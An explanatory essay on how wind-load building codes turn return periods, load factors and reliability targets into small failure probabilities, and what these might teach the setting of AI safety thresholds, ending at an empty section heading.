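# Wind-load codes as a model for AI catastrophe thresholds

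## What is a 1-in-50 wind, and what is an AI safety threshold?

Wind-load rules are the part of a building code that sets how strong a wind a structure must resist. Nobody can know the strongest wind that will ever hit a site, so the committees that write these rules pick a wind of stated rarity and require engineers to design for it. They usually state the rarity as a yearly probability. A 1-in-50 wind is a speed that the wind at a site has a 2% chance of exceeding in any one year.

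Governments and AI developers have begun to set AI safety thresholds. These are points, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer must add safeguards, report to someone or stop. Most are based on what a model can do, how much computing went into its training, or the size of a disaster. They seldom specify a probability or the period it covers. Wind codes have specified both for decades, so they could serve as a model for AI rules, though an odd one, because engineers have long records of wind but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes.

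### Return periods and what they add up to

The annual exceedance probability of a wind speed is the chance that the wind exceeds that speed at least once in a given year. The return period, which US codes call the "mean recurrence interval", is one divided by that probability, in years. A wind speed with a 2% annual exceedance probability therefore has a return period of 50 years. *Maps of Non-hurricane Non-tornadic Extreme Wind Speeds for the Contiguous United States*, from NIST, the US government's standards institute, likewise defines an N-year wind as one with a 1/N probability of being exceeded in any given year.

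A building stands for much longer than a year, so the yearly figure has to be added up. Call the return period T. The chance of getting through one year without an exceedance is 1 − 1/T. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through n years in a row is that number multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one exceedance is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

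When n is the structure's whole service life, P is the lifetime exceedance probability. The default service life in US practice is 50 years. For a 1-in-50 wind, the chance of no stronger wind in a given year is 0.98, and the chance of none in 50 years is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or 0.36. That leaves a 64% chance of a stronger wind at least once. For a 1-in-700 wind, the same calculation gives 6.9%.

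Even so, the phrase "700-year wind" misleads people. *Lost in Load Factors?* (Zhou and Fong, 2026), an article for practising structural engineers, corrects the common belief that such a wind comes once every 700 years. The 700 years is a long-run average. In the year after a 700-year wind, the chance of another is still 1 in 700. Over 700 years, the formula gives a 37% chance that no year brings such a wind, a 37% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do.

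Engineers can also work backwards from an acceptable chance of exceedance over a given number of years to the return period that meets it. A half-built frame is exposed for only a few years, while the finished building will stand for fifty. Zhou and Fong calculate that holding the chance of exceedance at 7% over a construction period of two to five years would require designing for a wind with a return period of only about 70 years, though the US guideline for construction loads sets a somewhat higher one. At the other extreme, US rules for certain liquefied natural gas plants cap the chance directly, at 0.5% over 50 years. *Wind Hazard Maps for Long Return Periods*, a commentary by the American Society of Civil Engineers, equates that to a 10,000-year wind.

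All of this assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. Hintermaier and Lin (2024), in *An Investigation of Climate Change Effects on Design Wind Speeds*, point out that the current US wind maps assume a stable climate, while warming will probably strengthen hurricanes. The return period of a given speed then changes from year to year, so the chance of avoiding that speed for 50 years is the product of fifty different yearly chances. If the yearly chance of exceeding it climbs steadily from 1 in 700 to 2 in 700 over a building's 50-year life, the lifetime probability is about 10% instead of 7%. Hintermaier and Lin therefore prefer to fix the lifetime probability and work back to a wind speed, though they acknowledge that a building can meet its lifetime limit and still exceed the old annual limit in its last years. Under a high-emissions scenario, they projected that design speeds in coastal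 counties would need to rise by 6% to 15% on average, depending on the building's type, lifetime and construction date.

A 700-year wind is defined for a single site. If 700 towns are far enough apart that their storms are independent, the chance that at least one of them gets its own 700-year wind this year is 63%. A country can therefore expect news of "once in 700 years" winds fairly often, even if its maps are correct.

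### Where the 1-in-50 figure stands now

A new edition of the wind part of *Eurocode 1* (2026), the common European standard for loads on structures, came out in March 2026. Its 2024 draft kept the 1-in-50 wind as the starting point, defined as a 10-minute mean wind with an annual exceedance probability of 0.02, measured 10 metres above flat open country. Countries can adjust some of the values in national annexes.

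Canada's national model code replaced the 1-in-50 wind with a 1-in-500 wind in its 2025 edition, published on 22 December 2025, as Canadian Contractor's *Sunday Big Read* (2026) reported. The committees behind the code had proposed the 50-year return period as the basis for wind loads in 2003, according to National Research Council Canada, and the code kept it through the 2020 edition. The national code is a template that each province has to adopt, which Canadian Contractor expected to take a year or two. Ontario's code, as amended in October 2025, adapts the 2020 edition, so the 1-in-50 wind remained in Canadian law when the national code changed.

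The United States moved earlier. ASCE 7, the standard from which American building codes take their loads, had a single map of 50-year winds up to its 2005 edition. The 2010 edition replaced it with maps of much rarer winds for different risk categories, which run from I to IV according to the consequences if the building fails. A barn would usually fall in category I, an ordinary office block in II and a hospital with an emergency department in IV. McAllister, Wang and Ellingwood (2018), in *Risk-Informed Mean Recurrence Intervals for Updated Wind Maps in ASCE 7-16*, describe the 2010 maps as covering 300-, 700- and 1,700-year winds, with categories III and IV sharing the last. After a new reliability analysis, they recommended a separate 3,000-year wind for category IV, which the standard now has.

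New York City's code, in a table headed *Basic design wind speed*, prints the consequences for all to see:

| Risk category | Return period (years) | Chance of exceedance in 50 years | Design gust in New York City (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 300 | 15% | 110 |
| II | 700 | 7% | 117 |
| III | 1,700 | 3% | 127 |
| IV | 3,000 | 1.6% | 132 |

The design wind for category IV is ten times rarer than the one for category I but, as the right-hand column shows, only 20% faster. Wind pressure grows with the square of speed, so the hospital has to resist about 44% more pressure than the barn. In this part of the wind climate, designing for a much rarer wind takes only moderately more strength, which is one reason engineers can build in generous margins.

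Codes that start from a 50-year wind multiply the resulting load by a safety margin, the load factor, while the newer maps build most of that margin into the wind speed itself. A European building designed for a 1-in-50 wind is therefore not fourteen times less safe than an American one. The old American method, which multiplied the load from a 50-year wind by 1.6, corresponds to a return period of roughly 700 years under the relation that Zhou and Fong use for places outside hurricane zones. Canada made a similar change. CHBA's *National Model Code Committee on Climatic Data*, an unofficial briefing by the country's home builders' association, reports that the committee calibrated the new values to keep risk about the same.

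### Exceedance, damage and collapse

The percentages in New York's table refer only to the wind exceeding the design speed, not to the building being damaged or collapsing. People often confuse these three events.

An exceedance is a weather event that an instrument could record even over an empty field. A sound building should withstand a small exceedance without much trouble, because American practice, as ASCE describes it, essentially requires the structural parts to stay elastic at the mapped winds, meaning that they bend and spring back. ASCE supplies separate maps of far rarer winds for designers who want to study the onset of collapse.

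Damage is harder to define. It can begin well below the design wind, with lost roof tiles or a window broken by a flying branch, and codes treat some forms of it quite leniently. For example, excessive sideways sway can crack partitions and cladding, but Zhou and Fong note that under US guidance engineers check sway against a wind with a return period of only 10 or 25 years. This check limits discomfort and repair bills. Engineers check strength, which protects the people inside, against a much rarer wind. For a category III building in Boston, the 10-year wind is about 74 mph, and the 1,700-year wind used for strength is 124 mph.

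Collapse is rarer still. According to the commentary to the 2005 US standard, the wind that would bring a structure to its design strength had a return period of about 500 years or somewhat more. The commentary added that real structures were unlikely to fail at that speed, partly because designers use conservative methods and don't count all of a structure's capacity. Duthinh, Main and colleagues (2008), in *Mean Recurrence Intervals of Failure Wind Loads*, tested this on a single steel frame of an industrial building. The commentary didn't define failure, so they first chose a working definition. They then simulated how the frame would deform past its elastic range under wind from different directions, and found that the wind that would make it fail had a return period of the order of 100,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 2,000 over 50 years.

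The result covers one frame, and it makes the building look safer than it is by assuming that the engineers know the wind forces and the behaviour of the steel almost perfectly. The official target allows a higher but still low probability of failure. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?*, the 2022 edition of ASCE 7 aims for an annual failure probability of 3 in 100,000 for ordinary category II structures and failures in which the material gives way gradually. Over 50 years that comes to about 0.15%. Reading the 7% in New York's table as the chance that an office block falls down during its lifetime therefore overstates the risk by a factor of more than forty.

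A building with missing bolts can also collapse in a wind far below the design speed, and wind maps do not include that risk.

### Four kinds of AI threshold

AI thresholds differ mainly in what they measure. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society on 98 statements about such thresholds. It defines three of the four kinds below, and the other, the incident threshold, comes from legislation.

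A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which duties apply. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training computation is easy to measure, but Schuett and colleagues found wide agreement that it should not be the only basis for judging whether a system is too dangerous, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. The closest equivalent in a wind code is a size limit. The Eurocode's wind rules cover buildings up to 200 metres tall, and a taller building needs more than those rules, however safe it is.

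A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A typical one is the ability to give someone without scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. Usage of the term varies. Schuett and colleagues count the matching safeguards as part of the threshold, and reserve "red line" for abilities that would be unacceptable regardless of safeguards.

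An incident threshold is an amount of harm, in deaths or money, that a law uses to define a catastrophe or a reportable event. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold specifies how severe an incident must be, but gives no figure for how likely one may be.

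A risk threshold sets a numerical limit on the probability of harm of a given severity. An invented example would be a rule that the chance of a company's models causing more than 1,000 deaths must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. The experts in the survey noted that reliable methods for estimating such probabilities are lacking, so nobody can easily tell when a company has exceeded the threshold.

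Of the four, only the risk threshold has the form of a wind engineer's statement. It matches the target for failures, 3 in 100,000 a year, rather than the 1-in-700 wind, because it describes harm to people and not the hazard a building may face. The survey's definition includes a probability and a severity but omits the period, which a wind engineer would always specify. A limit of 1 in 10,000 means something very different if it applies to each year, to each model released or to the entire life of a company.

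Borrowing from the wind codes raises two questions. Could a society openly accept a residual risk of AI catastrophe, the risk that remains after a developer has met every requirement, as New York does when it publishes its percentages in a table? And could AI rules specify the period over which to measure and count that risk, as wind codes specify the year, the service life and the seconds or minutes over which to average a gust?

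## How does a building code turn a 1-in-50 wind into a small chance of failure?

An engineer who designs an office block to a wind code reads a wind speed off a map, works out the forces that wind would put on each beam, column and connection, and checks that each part is strong enough. The result is a pass or a fail, and the engineer never calculates the chance that the building will fail. The code accounts for probability entirely through the numbers it supplies, which are the mapped speed and a handful of multipliers. A committee has chosen these so that parts that pass the check will very seldom break.

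### The engineer's check

The mapped speed, which statisticians extrapolate from a few decades of weather records, first has to become a pressure. When a flat wall stops air moving at 117 mph, the 700-year gust in New York City, the air pushes on it with about 1.7 kilopascals, roughly the weight of 170 kilograms on every square metre. The engineer then adjusts this figure for the building's shape and height and for the surrounding terrain. Zhou and Fong compress the whole step into one formula, in which V is the wind speed and a single coefficient C stands for all the adjustments:

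wind load = C × V² × load factor

Other loads act at the same time as the wind, and engineers multiply each by its own load factor. For an office in a storm, the total under current American rules is typically 1.2 times the weight of the structure, 0.5 times the weight of people and furniture, and 1.0 times the wind load, added together. The structure's weight gets a small safety margin because engineers can predict it well. The factor for people and furniture is below one because the floors are unlikely to be at their fullest during the worst storm of the building's life.

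On the other side of the check is strength. The engineer calculates a nominal strength from the specified material and dimensions, then multiplies it by a resistance factor, φ. This is less than one, to allow for weak material, inaccurate dimensions and imperfect formulas. The part passes if

φ × nominal strength ≥ total of the factored loads

Suppose the structure's weight bends a beam with a moment of 100 units, people and furniture add 80, and the 700-year wind adds 260. The factored total is 120 + 40 + 260 = 420. If φ is 0.85, a beam with a nominal strength of 500 counts as 425 and passes the check. One with a nominal strength of 490 counts as 416.5 and fails the check, so the engineer picks a bigger beam.

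Older codes used a single safety factor for everything, which could badly overstate safety when one load counteracted another. Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell gave an example in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, 1980). The weight of a structure compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, while the design wind pulls the base apart with 500. The net pull is 100 and the material can take 200, so the safety factor appears to be two. But if the wind blows about 10% faster, its load rises by about 20% to 600, and the net pull reaches 200. Engineers have blamed this weakness for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England. Ellingwood and colleagues proposed a separate check for such cases, using 0.9 times the weight and 1.3 times the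 wind load. The net pull is then 290, more than the material can take, so the design fails the check.

### Why a factor of 1.6 means a 700-year wind

The old American rule, a factor of 1.6 on the load from a 50-year wind, comes to nearly the same thing as today's 700-year map with a factor of 1.0. To show this, Zhou and Fong use a relation that Peterka and Shahid derived in 1998 from long wind records outside hurricane zones. If V_T is the speed with a return period of T years, then

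V_T / V_50 = 0.36 + 0.1 ln(12T)

Load grows with the square of speed, so multiplying the load by 1.6 has the same effect as multiplying the speed by √1.6, about 1.26. Setting the right-hand side to √1.6 and solving for T gives about 710 years.

The same arithmetic works for stricter rules. The old standard multiplied the wind load on category III buildings by a further 1.15, for a total factor of 1.84, which corresponds to a return period of about 1,770 years. The new map for that category uses 1,700 years. FM Global, an insurer that wants to limit property losses, starts from the 50-year wind and multiplies the load on roofs and cladding by 2.3. Zhou and Fong put the equivalent return period at about 8,800 years.

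A single load factor for a whole country can be right only on average. On a hurricane coast, wind speeds rise faster with return period than they do inland, so a factor of 1.6 on the true 50-year speed would correspond to a less rare wind there. Similarly, according to STRUCTURE magazine, the old snow factor of 1.6 came from averaging the snow statistics of eight locations, which made design loads too high in some regions and too low in others. The 2022 edition sets snow loads for each location to reach a chosen level of safety.

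The target for failure, about 3 in 100,000 a year, is far below the 1-in-700 yearly chance of the 700-year wind, and margins elsewhere in the check account for the difference. Suppose a steel beam only just passes and carries nothing but wind. The check counts only 85% of the beam's nominal strength (φ = 0.85), but in the data that Ellingwood and colleagues used, real beams were on average 7% stronger than nominal. The average beam can therefore carry 1.07 ÷ 0.85 = 1.26 times the load from the 700-year wind, a load that by Peterka and Shahid's relation would take a 3,300-year wind to produce. Wind loads also tend to be smaller than the formulas predict. Ellingwood and colleagues put the largest wind load in 50 years at 78% of the nominal value on average.

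However, a failure probability has to account for the full spread of beam strengths and storm loads, not just their averages, because some beams are weaker than average and some storms load a building more than expected.

### The reliability index

A part fails when its strength, R, is less than the load on it, S. Take S to be the largest load in 50 years, and suppose that both quantities are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the normal bell curve. Failure then means that ln R − ln S is below zero. If strength and load are independent, this difference also follows a bell curve. Its average is the logarithm of the median strength divided by the median load. Its standard deviation is approximately √(V_R² + V_S²), where V_R and V_S are the coefficients of variation of strength and load, meaning the standard deviation of each divided by its mean. (The approximation is good as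 long as neither is above about 0.3.)

The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between that average and zero:

β = ln(median strength / median load) / √(V_R² + V_S²)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Ellingwood and colleagues put V_R at 0.13 for a steel beam and V_S at 0.25 for the largest floor load in 50 years. The denominator in the formula for β is then 0.28, and a β of 3 requires a median strength 2.3 times the median load. For wind, they put V_S at 0.37, so a β of 3 would require a median strength more than three times the median load.

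When β is 3, the chance of failure over 50 years is Φ(−3) = 0.00135, or about 1 in 740. The period is 50 years because S is the largest load in that time. Dividing by 50 gives 2.7 in 100,000 a year, which the American standard rounds to 3 in 100,000. Making the floor beam about 15% stronger raises β from 3 to 3.5 and makes the beam's calculated chance of failure almost six times smaller.

### The targets in the American standard

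For decades, the committees that wrote the US standard worked to such targets without formally publishing them. The targets appeared in the commentary to the 2010 edition of ASCE 7 and were in the standard itself by the 2016 edition. Ronald Hamburger, who had chaired ASCE's general requirements committee, reproduced them in *The Performance Basis for ASCE 7-10* (Modern Steel Construction, 2010). The table gives the highest acceptable probability of failure, in chances per million per year, with β in brackets. It covers wind, snow and ordinary weight, but not earthquakes.

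| Type of failure | Category I | Category II | Category III | Category IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, and damage stays local | 125 (2.5) | 30 (3.0) | 12.5 (3.25) | 5 (3.5) |
| Either sudden or widely spreading | 30 (3.0) | 5 (3.5) | 2 (3.75) | 0.7 (4.0) |
| Both sudden and widely spreading | 5 (3.5) | 0.7 (4.0) | 0.25 (4.25) | 0.1 (4.5) |

(The magazine printed 50 per million beside β = 3.5 in two places. That is a slip for 5, the figure that the formula gives and that the magazine itself printed beside the third 3.5.)

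The limit for the most dangerous kind of failure in the hospital is 1,250 times stricter than the limit for the least dangerous kind in the barn. Limits are stricter for a connection that snaps than for a beam that sags slowly, because the sagging beam gives people time to leave. Each limit applies to a single member or connection. A building has hundreds of these, and one can fail without bringing down the rest, so the table does not give the chance that a whole building collapses.

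For earthquakes, the standard instead limits the chance of partial or total collapse if the most severe earthquake considered in design occurs. The limit is 10% for category I and II buildings, 6% for category III and 3% for category IV. Calculating an annual probability also requires knowing how often the ground shakes that hard.

### Where the targets came from

The committees based the figure of 30 in a million on buildings that were already standing, and nobody derived it from first principles.

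Ellingwood tells the history in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*. Until the 1960s, an engineer might keep the stress in a steel beam below 60% of the stress at which the steel yields, a safety factor of 5/3. That number was a value judgment by the standard's writers, and nobody knew the chance of failure it implied. The approach worked well while technology changed slowly enough for engineers to learn from experience. Then a run of disasters, including Hurricane Camille in 1969 and the collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena roof under snow and ice in 1978, exposed weaknesses in the codes. Meanwhile, researchers had learned to calculate reliability. In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood brought his three co-authors to the National Bureau of Standards to write one set of load rules for every building material.

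They started by calculating β for beams, columns, walls and connections that only just met the existing codes. The results ranged from 1.5 for some metal parts in tension to more than 7 for some masonry walls. Workmanship mattered a great deal. One type of brick wall had a β of 7.4 if an inspector had checked the work and 4.7 if nobody had. But most common designs fell in a narrower band, and Ellingwood and colleagues chose targets close to what they found there:

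| Main load | β in accepted designs | Target β | Calculated chance of failure in 50 years at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity (structure, people, snow) | 2.5 to 3.1 for typical steel and concrete beams | 3.0 | 0.13% |
| Wind | Falls towards 2 where wind dominates | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| Earthquake | 1.5 to 1.6 in Los Angeles, 2.0 to 2.1 in Boston | 1.75 | 4% |

For many mixtures of loads, they then calculated the strength that would hit the target exactly, and looked for the single set of factors that came closest to those strengths overall. They penalised designs that were too strong and too weak equally. This process, called calibration, was meant to keep new buildings about as safe overall as existing ones while reducing differences in safety between buildings.

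The final factors reflected judgment as well as calculation. The best factor for the weight of the structure was about 1.10, but Ellingwood and colleagues doubted that the profession would accept one so low, so they set it at 1.2. They gave floor loads and snow the same factor, 1.6, to keep the rules simple. For wind they chose 1.3, applied to the 50-year wind. Later editions moved the allowance for wind direction into a separate factor, which raised the wind factor to 1.6. The national standard adopted the new rules in 1982, and McAllister and Ellingwood's *Load Combination Requirements in ASCE Standard 7-10* presents the 2010 rules as a development of them.

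Millions of buildings had stood up to the weather for decades, so a committee that calibrated its code to match their safety was unlikely to be badly wrong. Calibration also avoids having to decide whether the public ought to accept the resulting risk. But it carries forward whatever past engineers happened to do, including any money they wasted. JCSS's *Target Reliability*, guidance from an international committee on structural safety, describes the alternative of adding strength until the extra cost outweighs the expected loss it prevents. JCSS adds that this is mainly possible when the losses are economic, rather than deaths, injuries or damage to culture.

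Calibration also needs a reference point, and frontier AI has no large stock of systems that have a long record and that most people already regard as safe enough.

### The dispute over wind

Under the 1980 targets, a part that mainly resists wind has a β of 2.5, which gives it a calculated chance of failure four to five times that of a part that mainly holds up a floor. This difference is hard to justify, and nobody chose it. It came from an old rule that let engineers raise the permitted stress by a third when wind was involved.

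Ellingwood and colleagues saw four ways to respond. The profession could show that its wind calculations were conservative and the real safety was higher, show that floors were stronger than they needed to be, justify a lower level of safety for wind, or raise the wind loads. They leaned towards thinking that the gap was smaller than it appeared, because cladding and neighbouring members share wind loads in ways the calculation left out, and because buildings did not seem to be having problems. But they kept the lower value and left the decision to "a profession-wide debate".

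That debate was still unsettled more than thirty years later, when McAllister and colleagues reran the analysis with new wind-tunnel data on wind direction. A storm's strongest gusts rarely hit a building from the angle at which it is weakest, and the new data showed that this helps more than previously assumed. With the revised figure, ordinary buildings were about as reliable under wind as under gravity loads. The current wind maps met the standard's targets, but only for winds other than hurricanes.

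The first of the four responses turned out to be largely right. Ellingwood was an author of both studies, so the second is not an independent check, but it rests on measurements that did not exist in 1980. The calculated chance of failure of existing buildings therefore fell substantially, even though no one had modified them.

### Why engineers call the probabilities notional

Ellingwood and colleagues called Φ(−β) a notional probability, meant for comparing designs rather than forecasting how often they fail. It cannot simply be the rate at which buildings fail if β can change while a building stays the same.

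The calculated chance of failure depends on the extreme tails of the curves, where there is almost no data. Under the normal curve, a quantity has a 0.13% chance of landing more than three standard deviations above its average. Under the extreme-value curve that the 1980 study used for wind, the chance is 1.2%, about nine times as high. Ellingwood and colleagues' method can allow for this difference only if engineers know which curve is right, and for laminated timber, test results conflicted on that question.

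β also depends on the method used to calculate it. For one steel beam, simple versions of the formula gave values from 3.97 to 5.26, depending on whether the engineer expressed the problem as stress or strength and which curve the formula assumed. Those values imply failure probabilities that differ by a factor of about 500, for the same beam and the same data. The more advanced method that the study adopted gave 5.14, and its result does not depend on how the engineer states the problem.

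Other inputs are partly guesses. Ellingwood and colleagues often had to use professional judgment to estimate the error in their own models. Even the mapped speed is uncertain. ASCE gives a standard error of 7 to 9 mph for the 700-year wind outside hurricane zones. The calculation, like the wind maps, also leaves out human error such as missing bolts.

Despite these problems, β is still useful for writing a code. If every calculation uses the same assumptions, many of the errors affect all designs alike, so a committee can still see that one type of beam is much less safe than another. The errors matter far more if someone compares the table's figure of 3 in 100,000 with the risk of flying or of a nuclear accident.

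### Who handles the probabilities

Ellingwood and colleagues write that the designer "is never required to consider probabilities per se." Committees list the ways a part can fail, decide how unlikely each should be, and turn those decisions into factors. The engineer applies the factors and compares load with strength. Two engineers who make the same assumptions about a beam should reach the same verdict, and a building inspector can check it without knowing statistics.

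One committee sets the load factors, which are the same for every building material. Separate committees for steel, concrete, masonry and timber choose their own resistance factors, so the steel committee can require more safety from a type of connection without reopening the debate over wind loads. Ellingwood and colleagues deliberately did not impose a safety target on any of the committees.

An engineer with an unusual design can now work with the probabilities directly. American codes had long allowed alternatives equivalent to the standard rules, but Modern Steel Construction notes that they had never defined "equivalent", which slowed approvals and exposed engineers to lawsuits. Since 2010, engineers have been able to use analysis or tests to show that a structure is at least as reliable as the standard rules would make it, measured against the published targets. The local building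 authority must still approve the design.

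## Which time windows does a wind code have to name?

New York City's code sets a design wind speed of 117 mph for an ordinary office block. That number depends on four time windows, and changing any of them can change the number even if the weather stays the same.

A wind code involves four time windows. The first is the averaging time, the period over which a single measurement averages the wind. For New York's figure, a gust speed, it is three seconds. An engineer has to know the averaging time to use the wind map correctly. The second is the sampling interval, the time between recorded measurements, which is an hour at many weather stations. It matters mainly to the people who draw the map. The third is the year, the period to which the 1-in-700 chance of a stronger gust applies. The fourth is the building's service life.

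### One storm, several wind speeds

Wind near the ground is turbulent, so its speed rises and falls within seconds, while the storm as a whole strengthens and fades over hours. An hourly average blends each surge with the lulls around it. The strongest gust in a storm, averaged over three seconds, is therefore much faster than the hourly mean.

Engineers convert between the two with a gust factor, which is the peak gust divided by the mean speed. Zhou and Kareem (2002), in *Definition of Wind Profiles in ASCE 7*, give the formula behind the American standard:

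gust factor = 1 + g × I

Here I is the turbulence intensity, the standard deviation of the wind speed divided by its mean, and g is the number of standard deviations by which the peak gust exceeds the mean. The standard sets I at 0.2 for open country, 10 metres above the ground. A curve published by C. S. Durst in 1960 gives a gust factor of 1.53 for a three-second gust, so g is 2.65.

The step from an hourly mean to a 10-minute mean is much smaller. The usual European factor is 1.06, according to Cook (2026), in *Evaluating the Effects of Disjunct Sampling and Averaging Time*. A storm with an hourly mean of 60 mph then has three wind speeds:

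| Averaging time | Highest wind speed | Wind pressure compared with the hourly mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 mph | 1.00 |
| 10 minutes | 64 mph | 1.12 |
| 3 seconds | 92 mph | 2.34 |

All three speeds are correct, but putting a speed from one row into a formula written for another gives the wrong load. The American load formula uses a three-second gust. If an engineer entered the hourly mean by mistake, the true gust would be 53% faster than the speed in the calculation. Because pressure grows with the square of speed, the true load would be 134% higher than the calculated one, more than the old load factor of 1.6 could cover.

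The same mistake also makes the stated probability wrong. A building meant to resist a 700-year gust would be designed for roughly a 9-year one, based on the relation between wind speed and return period that Zhou and Fong use for places outside hurricane zones.

Published gust factors are also less universal than they look in the table. Rough ground makes wind more turbulent, so with the turbulence values in the 1998 American standard, the factor at 10 metres ranges from 1.40 over the smoothest terrain to 2.19 in the centre of a large city. Zhou and Kareem also found that the standard was inconsistent, because two ways of calculating the gust factor from its formulas gave answers about 10% apart at some heights in built-up areas. Holmes, Allsop and Ginger (2014), in *Gust durations, gust factors and gust response factors*, calculated that Durst's curve corresponds to a turbulence intensity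 of 16.5%, and they advise against applying it universally.

Thunderstorm winds can rise and pass within minutes, so an hourly mean may mostly reflect the calm before and after. Lombardo studied thunderstorms recorded at Texas Tech University and in field campaigns, and found that engineers should not use Durst's curve for them at averaging times above 60 seconds.

Even the conversion from hourly to 10-minute wind speeds depends on the climate. Cook found a factor of about 1.11 in the United States, compared with 1.06 in Europe, and suggests this is because the large storms that cross America are only about half the size of the Atlantic storms that bring Europe's strongest winds.

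### Why countries chose different averaging times

Britain was the first country to base its design winds on probability. Its 1970 code used a three-second gust with a 50-year return period. Engineers chose gusts because they thought rough ground affected them less than it affected mean speeds, so a gust measured at an airfield would be a fair guide to gusts elsewhere. But Cook notes that gust records are much more likely than records of mean speeds to contain false high readings, and that one such reading a year can dominate the estimate of extreme winds. Once meteorologists had a good model of how the ground slows the wind, they could reliably correct mean speeds from one place to another. In 1995 Britain changed to hourly means and accounted for gusts by calculation.

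The Eurocode then adopted 10-minute means, which matched the way weather stations report under the rules of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO).

The United States started with a more unusual measure, the fastest mile. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Fastest mile* defines it as the highest speed of any single "mile" of wind to pass a station during a set period, usually a day. The averaging time is the time that mile takes to pass, which is 60 seconds at 60 mph, 40 seconds at 90 mph and 30 seconds at 120 mph. Design winds for two places on the same map could therefore have different averaging times.

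The 1995 edition of the American standard replaced the fastest mile with a three-second gust. IIBEC (2008), an association of building-enclosure consultants, ranks this as the most significant of that edition's changes to the wind rules. The main reason was that the National Weather Service had stopped collecting fastest-mile data (Solari and Kareem, 1998, *On the formulation of ASCE7-95 gust effect factor*). Many stations recorded gusts, so the new map could use data from 485 of them, up from 129 for the old map. The committee also wanted one measure that designers, building officials, forecasters and the public would all understand.

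Changing the averaging time meant rewriting other parts of the load calculation. A one-minute average smooths out short gusts, so the old method multiplied the load by a factor above one to account for them. A three-second gust speed already includes them. The new factor is close to one for a very small, stiff structure and lower for a large one, because a gust does not strike the whole face of a large building at once. The 1995 edition set it at 0.8 or 0.85 for ordinary stiff buildings, after the committee had cut the calculated values by 10% to keep loads near those of the previous edition. Towers that sway with the gusts can still need a factor above one. Solari and Kareem work through the example of a 600-foot building in a city centre and get a factor of 1.055.

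This is how codes with very different wind speeds can produce similar buildings. An hourly mean is a good starting point if the rest of the formula is designed for one.

Cook thinks Europe's 10-minute average is a poor compromise because it only partly includes short thunderstorm gusts. He would use three-second gusts where thunderstorms produce the strongest winds, as in most of the United States, and hourly means where large, slow storms do, as in Britain. The Eurocode covers both kinds of climate, and he suggests switching to gusts in the parts of Italy where thunderstorms dominate.

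### Gusts with the wrong label

For years, Australia's wind standard used a "three-second gust" that researchers later showed was not a three-second gust. The confusion came from the Dines anemometer, the country's main wind instrument from the 1930s. A tube faces into the wind, the pressure raises a float in a chamber of water, and a pen fixed to the float draws the speed on a rotating drum. From about the mid-1980s, the Bureau of Meteorology replaced these instruments with cup anemometers, which use spinning cups. At a few sites the two types ran side by side and gave different readings. When Cyclone Vance struck Learmonth in 1999, a Dines recorded a peak gust about 15% higher than a cup anemometer no more than 20 metres away.

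*Extreme Windspeed Baseline Climate Investigation Project* (Ginger, Cechet and colleagues, 2011) sought to explain the difference by comparing overlapping records from seven stations, modelling the Dines numerically, and applying controlled pressures to real instruments. The Dines measured averages over one to ten minutes accurately, but in gusts its float bobbed at its natural frequencies and overshot.

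The new cup instruments also read lower by comparison because the Bureau, on the WMO's advice, was applying a three-second moving average to their readings, which flattens the shortest peaks. Together, the two effects made the ordinary Dines read 7% to 13% higher than the cups, and the high-speed Dines, which the Bureau used in cyclone regions, 12% to 21% higher. A 21% increase in wind speed raises the load by 46%.

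The standard's "three seconds" came from an older way of describing how quickly the Dines anemometer responded, not from averaging its readings over that time. Ginger and colleagues called the label misleading. The standard now defines its design gust as a moving average over 0.2 seconds. Holmes and Ginger explain in *The gust wind speed duration in AS/NZS 1170.2* that the design speeds stayed the same, so the correction did not affect building design.

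If the label had been left alone, a committee might later have combined the new readings with the old ones, believing both were three-second gusts. Australia's winds would have appeared to weaken, and the committee might have mistakenly lowered the design speeds. Holmes and Ginger provide correction factors to prevent this.

The American three-second gust has a similar flaw. The speeds behind the 1995 map came from a cup anemometer that drew its readings on a chart, and the committee judged the peaks on the chart to last two or three seconds. Kwon and Kareem (2014), in *Revisiting Gust Averaging Time and Gust Effect Factor in ASCE 7*, point out that such a peak is not the same as a three-second moving average, which the formula for the gust effect is based on. The wind speed and the gust effect may therefore use different windows. Kwon and Kareem worked out an equivalent averaging time from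 the instrument's response and adjusted the formula to match. Holmes and colleagues found that the problem is general, because common anemometers typically record gusts much shorter than three seconds.

American airports later switched to automated stations, whose first wind sensors averaged over five seconds. Dombrowsky's National Weather Service notice, *Automated Surface Observing System Wind Sensor Replacement*, announced new sensors that would use the WMO's three-second window. A long American gust record can therefore contain three different averaging windows, and researchers who use such a record have to decide which window to assume for the oldest gusts. Hintermaier and Lin, for instance, treated gusts from before the mid-1990s as three-second gusts and converted the later five-second ones to match.

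Three seconds may also be the wrong length. At 117 mph, nearly 160 metres of air passes in that time. Holmes and colleagues calculate that a three-second gust suits an area the size of a tall building's face, so it averages out the smaller gusts that can load a window or a patch of roof. In *Assessment of the Main Wind Force Resisting System Provisions of ASCE/SEI 7-22*, Kopp, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the current American rules with wind-tunnel data for 50 building shapes. They averaged the measured pressures over a third of a second for squat buildings and one second for slender ones, while the standard's theory uses three seconds. Some of the standard's peak loads came out too low, mainly, they think, because the theory doesn't capture the turbulence measured in the wind tunnel.

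### What happens between readings

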